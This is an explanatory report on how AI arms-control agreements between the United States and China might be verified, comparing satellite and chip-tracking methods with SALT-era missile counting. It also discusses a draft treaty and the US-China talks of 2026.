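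## What outsiders can see of a country's AI programme

SALT could limit missiles because satellites could count silos, which took many months to build, never moved and had only one use. Two governments that wanted to limit AI without describing their programmes to each other would need to count something similar.

The closest equivalent is the large data centre. Companies train the most capable AI models on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which need a building, a lot of electricity and cooling equipment. Researchers often measure a site's computing power, or compute, in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip from 2022) that would match its speed.

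### What a photograph shows

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the private research group finds and measures AI data centres, mostly from public records and commercial satellite images. Its analysts look for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a warehouse of similar size would have only trucks and loading areas around its edges. When Epoch's analysts read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings, which matched an Amazon site in Indiana.

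The cooling equipment also gives a rough idea of a site's size, because nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. Epoch's analysts count the units, measure the fans, and apply a formula based on the specifications of several hundred products. At a Google building in Omaha they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit document gave almost the same figure.

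Most estimates of a data centre's power are approximate. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its power figures to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so when it estimates 100 MW, the true figure is usually between 71 and 140 MW. Its analysts once mistook condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated the site's power at an impossible 1.5 GW. Amazon's standard data centres can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside.

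In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images reveal little about how many chips a site has, what type they are, or how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists replies that images still show construction progress and allow a broad estimate of capacity. Its study of two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, found that company announcements did not always match the images. Epoch's results support the Federation's view on power and Heim and Pilz's view on chips. Epoch usually infers the type of chip from records of what the owner has bought, because the images do not show it.

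A government can take such photographs without the other side's permission, as it could in 1972.

### From megawatts to chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. They base this on the datasheet for Nvidia's server, which holds eight H100s and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. A cluster of 100,000 chips needs 12,500 of these servers, which together draw up to 127.5 MW. The largest AI site in the world in 2024 was about that size.

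Newer chips need less power for the same amount of compute. The table shows the example recalculated from Epoch AI's figures for the five largest sites at the end of November 2026, and from its *Huawei Horinger*, which covers a Chinese campus in Inner Mongolia. The power figures cover only computing equipment. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 percent.

| Site | Power (MW) | Compute (thousand H100-equivalents) | Power for 100,000 H100-equivalents (MW) |
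|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,246 | 1,475 | 84 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 818 | 127 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | 1,019 | 81 |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | 676 | 770 | 88 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 | 769 | 83 |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 170 | 81 | 210 |

Sites need different amounts of power for the same computing capacity, mostly because they use different chips. The sites that need 81 to 88 MW per 100,000 H100-equivalents mainly use recent Nvidia chips, while New Carlisle uses Amazon's own and Horinger uses Huawei's. An analyst who knew only that a site drew 100 MW could not tell whether it held about 48,000 H100-equivalents or about 124,000.

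The site in the example is also no longer one of the largest. Colossus 2 has nearly fifteen times as much compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the highest power at any single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the highest compute has doubled every seven months. The largest sites are therefore becoming easier to see, but a fixed amount of compute is becoming harder to find because it needs less power. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chip performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, a site equal to 100,000 H100s would need less than 10 MW in about five years. Performance per watt improved more slowly between the H100 and the chips at Abilene, so it could take perhaps twice as long.

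An agreement that limited only the largest sites could therefore rely on satellites for longer than one that limited a fixed amount of compute.

### How small a site satellites can find

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, tried to work out how small a data centre must be for outsiders to be unable to find it. They compared eight proposals for controlling AI chips by international agreement and divided the work into three tasks: watching chips whose location is known, keeping new chips under control, and finding hidden ones. They expect finding hidden chips to be the first of these tasks to become impractical as smaller amounts of compute come to matter.

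The evidence comes from equipment catalogues, American building statistics, and a test of image-recognition software. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs about 10 MW and usually has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so such a site would look unusual.

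Smaller sites look much more ordinary. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with the kind of air conditioning found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

The number of places to check also grows. Koopmanschap and Barten take their counts from a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim, who were 70 percent confident in the range for sites above 10 MW.

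| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Data centres worldwide above this power |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | No direct estimate; between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 |

American photo interpreters kept track of 1,618 Soviet ICBM launchers in 1972, so a list of all data centres above 10 MW would have been short enough to manage, at least in 2023. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 MW makes the list 8 to 90 times as long, and it still covers only buildings known to be data centres. A site drawing 0.1 MW would not stand out among the millions of other commercial buildings in the United States alone.

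The 10 MW threshold is uncertain. When the researcher Joshua Clymer tested the software, it recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed every one below, but the sample contained only four of the smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Their threshold also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. They do not rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger one would be difficult to conceal.

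Whether 10 MW is small enough depends on what an agreement forbids. Four of the eight proposals ban training a model with more than a certain number of arithmetic operations, and their limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. An H100 can perform at most about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 8-bit precision that developers often use for training. If 10,000 of them ran at 40 percent of that speed, together they would perform:

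10,000 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 7.9 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

A site just too small for satellites to find would reach the strictest limit, 10²⁴, in about 35 hours and 10²⁵ in about 15 days, but it would need four years to reach the loosest, 10²⁷. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over several data centres, so even a complete list of large sites would not account for every large run.

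### Heat and electricity

A photograph of a finished data centre does not show whether it is running. Infrared images can help, because chips that run day and night keep a building within a narrow range of temperatures. Satellites can take such images without permission. Drones get much closer, and Epoch's analysts have used their thermal images to judge when a site began operating, but a foreign government can keep drones out of its airspace. Radar satellites can follow construction at night and through cloud, but they do not show what is inside a building.

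Electricity records could help identify a data centre by its pattern of use. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a data centre's demand stays nearly flat. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American government count of 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Detailed electricity records belong to the utilities of the country being watched, so an outside government would need that country's cooperation or have to steal them. Without the records, it can still photograph power lines and substations, which show roughly how much electricity a site could receive.

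### Signals and people

AI training produces no equivalent of the telemetry that American listening posts picked up from Soviet missile tests. The chips exchange enormous amounts of data, but over cables inside the site. The traffic that leaves the building is modest and irregular. Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions have to be close to the building, so they are more useful for checking a suspected site than for finding one.

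Human sources could reveal more than any of these instruments, because an engineer knows what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of people have the expertise to contribute to the most advanced AI development or chip-making. An agency could notice if many of them stopped publishing or changed jobs. A large secret project would also need builders, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might talk.

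*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) lists intelligence work among six main ways to verify an agreement, and satellite images among less robust supplements. Spying might work without the other side's cooperation, but the paper calls its effectiveness unclear and notes that third parties would have trouble checking the results. Two of the other main methods, protected whistleblowing and interviews with staff, require the watched government to let its citizens speak. The Soviet government, which would not brief its own ambassador on its bombers, is unlikely to have agreed to that. Evidence from a spy would also be hard to use in a complaint, because it could reveal intelligence sources and methods. For the same reason, American officials were reluctant to say which telemetry channels they needed.

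### Following the chips

SALT's negotiators counted launchers rather than missiles. Scher and Thiergart recommend the opposite for AI, tracking chips from the factory onwards and relying less on finding the data centres that hold them. Fewer than 20 factories make AI chips. Scher and Thiergart doubt that outsiders could reliably detect every data centre that matters, and they point out that more than 80 percent of data-centre electricity in 2024 went to work other than AI, so a search would mostly turn up irrelevant sites.

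Some parts of the supply chain depend on even fewer companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips. A country that imports its chips therefore leaves records with foreign companies, and other governments can study those records without that country's help.

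Analysts can already learn a good deal from public data. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports on a database of chip sales compiled from company accounts and analysts' estimates. Using later figures from Epoch, Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch could trace 15.7 million of these, or 78 percent, to the company that owns them. Another 1.12 million belonged to unidentified Chinese owners, and 3.36 million to other owners, including smaller companies and unknown ones.

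Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace most of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, but the limit is very loose, because a million H100s would equal Stargate Abilene, one of the largest sites in the world. A single site of that size would be hard to hide from satellites. Hidden chips would be most likely to escape both chip records and satellite photographs if they were spread across many small sites or a few carefully concealed medium-sized ones.

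Supply records are less informative about a country that makes its own chips, but analysts can still use them to estimate the most it could produce. Epoch AI has estimated Huawei's output from the amount of high-bandwidth memory it can obtain. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Analysts can make this estimate without Huawei publishing anything, but they need to know how much memory Chinese factories produce, and that will matter more as domestic production grows. Epoch expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028.

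### Data centres under the sea

Companies have put small data centres on the seabed, where cold water removes the heat. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a government could hide a large one there. Its hypothetical site has 100,000 H100-equivalents and would draw about 150 MW, including about 70 MW for the chips. It would need 75 to 100 sealed pods, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares. Microsoft's best-documented trial, off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, used one pod, which drew 240 kW.

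Teague and colleagues found that such a site would be hard to detect once it was running. In most coastal waters, its heat would change the surface temperature less than natural variation does. Optical and radar satellites cannot see pods at that depth. Underwater microphones could pick up the hum of the electrical equipment, but probably only from within 5 to 20 kilometres. A coastal state controls the sea out to 22 kilometres, so outsiders would need its permission to place sensors that close, or would have to place them secretly. The hum would also resemble that of wind farms, ships and pumping stations.

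Building the site would be much easier to notice. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require similar work on pressure hulls. About 60 ships worldwide lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them could lay a large enough power cable. These ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can look for any that stop.

Satellites might not see the hulls being built, because a yard could build pods under a roof, as the Soviets did with submarines. But the pods would eventually have to leave the hall, and a ship would have to lay the cable in the open. A more serious limitation is that observers might miss the cable if a country laid it before satellite monitoring began, or if the work looked like an ordinary commercial project.

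Repairs would give observers more chances to detect the site. Teague and colleagues cite a 54-day training run by Meta on 16,384 H100s that was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times, about once every three hours. If interruptions increased in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Many faults require someone to unplug a part or clean a connection, so the operator would need a lot of spare equipment or frequent visits by ship.

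These calculations are rough, since nobody has built an underwater site close to this scale. Teague and colleagues conclude that a government determined to hide a data centre would probably find that easier on land.

### How much of China the public counts cover

Epoch AI's public database of data centres began in November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). A year later it covered 99 sites and an estimated 45 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 78 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten, working from earlier figures, had put coverage at 15 percent. Much of the gap in coverage therefore came from analysts not having had time to study more sites, rather than from deliberate concealment.

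Coverage of China is much thinner. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which reuses Epoch's data, notes that only three of the 86 sites in an earlier edition were Chinese, and attributes this to the limits of open sources. According to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), China had 633 "hyperscale and large" data centres in 2023. Most of these probably do little AI work, so three out of 633 is not a coverage rate, but an analyst would still have to rule them out. Epoch's methods also work best in the United States, where local governments publish building and air-quality permits and companies advertise their projects.

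Once analysts have found a Chinese site, they can track its construction and estimate its computing capacity, as they did with the Horinger campus. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023, after an official ceremony. In June 2025 the first building was structurally complete, and coloured smears in a satellite image suggested that its cooling fans were turning. In March 2026 an image showed water vapour above the cooling towers. By May a second building had moving fans and cars parked in front, and by August a third was operating. From these observations, Epoch AI estimated that the campus had 170 MW of computing equipment and 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 5.5 percent of the compute at Colossus 2 in late November.

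Analysts needed more than photographs to estimate compute. They inferred the type of chip from what Huawei was producing, and adjusted for the reported share of server racks in use in the surrounding district, about 76 percent. They estimated when another building would open partly from a local government announcement. If the Chinese government stopped publishing such information, outsiders would still see the buildings, fans and cooling towers. Epoch's usual margin of error gives a range of about 121 to 238 MW for the power estimate alone.

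By comparison, the American count of Soviet ICBM launchers was within one percent of the total Moscow declared in 1979. Intelligence agencies with their own satellites and spies presumably know more about Chinese data centres than Epoch does, but they do not publish their counts.

### What stays under the roof

At the largest and newest sites, analysts can sometimes tell an AI data centre from an ordinary one by satellite, though Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can be used this way. At Horinger, Epoch's analysts concluded that two of the three zones had the heavy cooling that AI chips need and that the third did not. But the cooling does not show what the chips are doing. The same chips can be used to train a new model, answer questions from millions of customers, or run experiments for a university. Epoch often cannot find out which company is using a site, because the rental contracts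 are secret.

A satellite also cannot show which model a company is training or what that model will be able to do. It can see the data centre but not the model, just as it could see a missile launcher but not the warheads under the missile's nose cone. SALT II dealt with hidden warheads by counting every missile of a type tested with multiple warheads (MIRVs) as if it carried them. A similar rule for AI might count every large data centre as if it were full of AI chips, but it would over-count far more, since most data centres do other work.

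American analysts could also learn about warheads from flight tests, but a company can train and test a model without anything leaving the building. Outsiders can examine the model if the company releases it, but a government that wanted to keep the model secret would not allow that.

A given amount of compute also yields more capability over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year. A model that required 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have required about 1,000 two years later. The developers with the most compute can use the better methods too, so they may well stay ahead. Counting the largest sites would therefore still give some indication of who is leading. But a limit on compute would lose its effect quickly. If the threefold rate continued for five years, the term of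 the 1972 Interim Agreement, the same chips could do work that would have needed about 240 times as many at the start.

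## A draft AI agreement that borrows the satellite clause

A limit on compute that satellites can check only roughly would also need other evidence of compliance. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such an agreement in fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley that regards AI far more capable than people as a threat to human survival. They took their wording on national technical means from the ABM Treaty and added declarations, inspections and informants, which SALT lacked. No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

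### What the draft would limit

Nobody can reliably predict what an AI model will be able to do before training it, so the draft limits training compute. It bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit that between 50 and 100 companies' models had already exceeded by mid-2025. One of them was DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using those models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

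Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either country's inspectors could refuse. Smaller runs would need no permission. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training methods and chips, to stop developers from using them to get around the ceiling.

Each country would have 120 days to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) and place it in a declared facility. It would give a new technical body a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and update the register every 90 days. Each country would also give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. The technical body would track new chips from the factory.

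The United States and China would at first be the only members of the governing council. The technical body would pass both governments everything it received, and each would also use its own intelligence agencies for verification. Either could ask for an inspection of a suspected site, and the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the council's approval. Inspectors could make up to 20 such visits a year to any one country. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum abroad.

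These powers are limited because the council acts only by consensus. The United States and China could each veto an inspection on its own territory and block a finding that it had broken the agreement. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for these visits, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. Like SALT's consultative commission, the draft's council could not rule against either of the two main parties without that party's consent.

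As a last resort, the draft agreement allows a party with credible evidence of a forbidden project to sabotage or bomb the facilities involved. The council reviews the attack afterwards.

### The clause without its exception

The draft agreement keeps the 1972 promises against interference and concealment but leaves out the sentence that exempted current building practices. It also defines national technical means to include "cyber" and "signals" capabilities as well as satellites.

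The missing sentence affects how anyone would judge a new roof built over the cooling fans on top of a data centre. Fans need open air, so an owner has little commercial reason to cover them. Owners commonly build walls around fans to reduce noise for the neighbours, but these leave the fans visible from above. The roof would prevent an analyst from estimating the number of chips in the building, which the register is supposed to state, so it would very probably count as deliberate concealment.

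An owner who had chosen a design without rooftop fans, perhaps one that releases its heat into a river, would hide just as much and have a better excuse. Under the 1972 wording, old photographs would have helped decide such a case, but the draft has no such baseline. The case would therefore depend on whether the owner meant to hide something, which a photograph cannot show.

A private power supply is easier to justify. American developers already install gas turbines beside data centres because the grid cannot supply them quickly enough. The turbines, pipeline and exhaust are visible from outside. Generating power on site mainly deprives outsiders of the utility's records, which a foreign government had no right to see anyway. A cheat could hide the chips better inside an aluminium smelter, using the power lines already there. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every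 smelter for this reason. This disguise would clearly break the clause, but satellites alone might never reveal it.

Encrypted traffic is the hardest case. Encryption is ordinary practice, since almost every company uses it to keep out thieves, but it also impedes anyone listening for signals. SALT II had a sentence that allowed encryption except where it impeded verification, and the draft has no equivalent. An eavesdropper on a cable between two data centres could still measure how much encrypted data passed, and a heavy, steady flow might suggest that the sites were training one model together. Filling the cable with meaningless data to disguise the flow would be much harder than encryption to explain as ordinary security, but a government that complained about it would reveal that it had tapped the cable.

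If the word "cyber" makes breaking into a company's computers a lawful means of verification, a company that finds the intruder and shuts it out might be interfering with that means. The clause protects only methods consistent with international law, and governments disagree about whether that covers hacking. The drafters also want AI companies to improve their security against model theft, so a real treaty would have to specify whether security or verification takes priority.

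In 1975 a suspicious shelter over an American missile silo led to questions in Geneva. Under the draft agreement, a suspicious roof could become part of the evidence for an air strike, so the parties would have more reason than SALT's negotiators had to agree in advance on what a building may look like.

### Two limits and a silent party

Suppose a country signs an agreement that contains only a numerical limit and the satellite clause, and volunteers no other information. The other side's ability to check compliance would depend on what the agreement limits.

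An agreement could copy the 1972 freeze on missile silos and forbid both countries from starting to build any data centre above 100 MW after a set date. As with the silos, neither country would need the other to disclose its total to check compliance.

Size would cause more trouble. Given Epoch AI's usual margin of error, a site that drew 140 MW would look like 100 MW or less about one time in ten. The parties could avoid arguing over each estimate by adopting a counting rule that assigns a fixed number of megawatts to a fan of a given width, whatever the chips inside draw. They would need a rule for campuses too, since a builder could put up two 90 MW halls side by side and call them separate sites. They could also count every large data centre as an AI site unless its design visibly ruled that out.

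The draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations per training run is another matter. The compute in a run is:

operations = number of chips × top speed × share of that speed achieved × time

Satellites help only in estimating the number of chips, and even there they help little. A 100 MW site might hold 48,000 to 124,000 H100-equivalents, which at half their top speed would reach 10²⁴ operations in about two to six hours. A photograph would show that the site could have broken the limit on any given day, but not whether it did.

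SALT II's counting rule assumed the worst about what closed silos held. A similar rule for AI training would put every large data centre in the world over the limit from the first day, in effect banning them. It would allow only sites too small to reach 10²⁴ operations in some fixed period. If that period were a year, the largest permitted site would have about 32 H100s.

Scher and colleagues work out how quickly clusters of different sizes would reach their two thresholds. They also rate how useful each detection method would be to a foreign government.

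| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Usefulness of satellites |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | High |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | High |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Some |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | None |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | None |

This explains why the draft requires so much disclosure. Its threshold of 16 H100s is about 600 times smaller than the smallest cluster for which the draft rates satellites highly. For clusters between those sizes, it relies on mandatory registers, sales records, inspections and whistleblowers.

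The table also shows how little time there would be to act. A cluster of about 2,300 H100s could finish a banned run in the five days an accused country has to explain itself. The drafters respond that they set the ceiling below the level at which they expect models to become dangerous, so one violation of this size need not be a disaster.

For a party that says almost nothing, the facts needed to check the two limits divide as follows.

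| Fact | Needed for | How the other side could establish it |
|---|---|---|
| A large data centre exists at a certain place | Both limits | Observation |
| When construction began | Sites | Observation |
| Its power in megawatts | Sites | Observation, with a counting rule for close cases |
| Whether nearby buildings form one site | Sites | Counting rule |
| Whether it is an AI site | Both limits | Counting rule |
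| Number and type of chips | Training | Declaration, checked against sales records |
| Share of time spent on training | Training | Declaration, checked on site |
| Whether several sites trained one model | Training | Declaration, checked on site |

Other countries could therefore see whether a party that disclosed nothing was keeping to a limit on large sites, but not whether it was keeping to a limit on training. To give the assurance the draft demands, that party would have to show foreign inspectors its training code and data before every medium-sized run, which is far more than the Soviet Union disclosed in ten years of SALT.

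### What monitoring gives away

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that governments rarely agree to limit arms because a country has to reveal enough to show that it is complying, but what it reveals may also help a rival attack it. If reassuring the rival requires the country to reveal more than it safely can, the two cannot make a deal even when both want one. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies this argument to AI.

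The draft has this problem too. Washington and Beijing would learn from its register where nearly all of each other's AI chips were, and the agreement also permits attacks on those chips. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that consolidated chips are easier to disable, but a general would see that as a reason not to sign.

The best reply is that the largest sites are no more secret than missile silos were, so an attacker would learn little from a list of their locations. But a register would reveal much more about smaller and military sites. The draft allows lighter inspection of sensitive facilities to make it easier for governments to accept, but a government would also be most likely to hide a forbidden project there.

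Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, imagines a more modest agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let a joint body monitor them. It would give warning of these runs but not limit them. Even so, records of chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, where its bottlenecks are, and how fast the state could mobilise its computers in a crisis. As AI tools get better at catching violations, they also get better at extracting such secrets, including from data collected years earlier.

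He thinks this could become a cycle. A government that fears leaks hands over less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement at home use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of leaks. Better monitoring technology could then make agreement harder.

Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability. Monitoring equipment should report whether the inspected country is complying and as little else as possible, and that country should be able to check what information leaves the building. The draft does nearly the opposite. It forbids its technical body to filter or withhold anything from the two main governments, because neither is likely to trust a summary written by someone else. Daley admits that nobody has shown that filtering works against a determined state, and that his measures would slow the cycle rather than end it.

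Negotiators could also ask for less, such as a limit on new large sites. This limit would not require anyone to enter a laboratory, so little would set off Daley's cycle. But it would constrain training only loosely.

In their 2025 paper on verifying AI agreements, Baker, Kulp and their co-authors describe six largely independent methods. Three use security features in the chips or devices attached to them, and three depend on people. The methods are redundant, so no single one has to be reliable. If each had an even chance of missing a violation and the chances were fully independent, all six would miss it only one time in 64.

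A closed government makes the six methods less independent. A single decision to bar foreign equipment and keep its citizens from talking would remove five of them and leave only intelligence work, which has an even chance of failing. So the calculation is most encouraging about countries that are already fairly open. A secretive state might well accept a sealed device on a cable more readily than a foreigner interviewing its engineers, since it could examine the device first, but the technology is immature. Scher and colleagues expect chip-based monitoring to need another two to five years of development before it could resist a capable state, and they want inspectors on site until then.

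### Whether China would comply

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject AI arms control altogether. Dodge is a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. They argue that Beijing favours AI agreements because it intends to cheat, while American courts would hold American companies to every term. China is also behind in chips and leading models, so it would gain from anything that slowed the United States.

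Their evidence about China comes from trade, and they give no example of China breaking an arms control agreement. Their arms control examples are Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union. They call the Soviet record of compliance extremely poor, but in the 1970s it was more mixed. The first American commissioner to the SALT I commission knew of only one clear violation, though the Krasnoyarsk radar later gave critics a much stronger case. They acknowledge that the Versailles powers knew about the German violations and did nothing, so the failure was one of enforcement.

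The objection about unequal enforcement is stronger. An engineer at an American company who discovered a forbidden project could go to a lawyer, a reporter or a congressional committee. An engineer in China would take a far greater risk by reporting one, whatever the treaty promised about asylum. The draft's whistleblower provisions would therefore probably expose American violations more readily than Chinese ones. Smuggling weakens the usual reply, which is that foreign suppliers' sales records would help to expose Chinese violations. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million undeclared H100s into China by 2025.

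Dodge and Hochberg also hold that verification is impossible in principle, because the same model can write a legal brief and then help with a cyberattack without any change for an inspector to find. According to their footnote, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument, based on one author's conversation with it. The argument is sound for the use of finished models, but the draft limits how people build new ones, which takes large numbers of chips and can take months. Its authors agree that policing the use of existing models would be much harder.

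Dodge and Hochberg want strict export controls on chips, chip-making tools and remote access to computers, rather than a treaty. But they describe leaks in the current controls, citing fraud charges in Singapore over diverted Nvidia servers and Chinese organisations that sought restricted chips through cloud services. To enforce stricter controls, Washington would have to know where the chips were, which is the main purpose of the draft's tracking system. Both approaches would therefore require much the same count of chips, though they differ over whether China would take part.

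### Which side would be the closed one

In SALT the Soviet Union was clearly the closed party. In AI each country is open about different things.

Outsiders can study American data centres much more easily than Chinese ones, but Chinese models are often easier to study than American models. Several Chinese companies let anyone download their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, while leading American companies keep their best models on their own computers and disclose little about how they trained them.

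Weights are useful evidence of what a model can do, but they do not show how much compute went into it. A common estimate multiplies the number of weights in use at any moment by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. For DeepSeek-V3, the company reported 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

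Anyone who downloads the model can check that it uses 37 billion active parameters. The figure of 14.8 trillion training tokens comes from DeepSeek's own report, so it is a declaration. If the company had used twice as much data, the published files would not plainly show it.

China would be the closed party under a limit on large sites, and American analysts would have to find its data centres without much help. Both countries would be closed under a limit on training compute, and Chinese officials might complain with some justification that American companies disclosed less than theirs. American laboratories could object to foreign inspectors reading their training code as strongly as Soviet generals objected to visitors at missile bases, and would have commercial as well as military reasons. Chinese openness could also end quickly. Companies publish weights because it suits them, and a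 government that wanted a secret military model would not release it.

### The talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials have begun to discuss AI regularly, but they have announced nothing that resembles the draft. Their teams discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Later that month, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

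Before a further summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to help the two governments prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and warn each other directly of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. It is unclear whether the formal session promised for November took place.

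Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told an American broadcaster that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), has Xi urging that AI always remain under human control, a broader phrase that does not mention weapons. In 1972 Brezhnev had worried about an agreement that looked different in Moscow and Washington. Trump said that he and Xi would create "some common safety mechanisms", as quoted in Polish by TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*, but the report does not describe them. He also opposed global AI regulation at the summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI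 Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

As officials have described them, these commitments include no numerical limits and no promise about satellites. Neither government could use satellites to see whether an officer on the other side had approved the use of a weapon. An incident channel depends on each country choosing to report its own accidents, so a secretive government could maintain the channel without ever reporting one.

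Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual route to their agreement that begins with similar steps. The two leaders would first make a joint declaration on forbidden uses of AI. Their governments would then set up secure lines of communication, and later make yearly confidential reports that include the location and capacity of data centres. The two governments have started on the declaration and the communication, but neither has publicly offered the reports, which would be the first step to require data.

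The dispute over chips continues. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Beijing objected. The restriction may also reduce what outsiders can learn, because a Chinese company that rents computers abroad leaves records with a foreign supplier, while one that turns to domestic chips leaves them mostly in China. The two presidents were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
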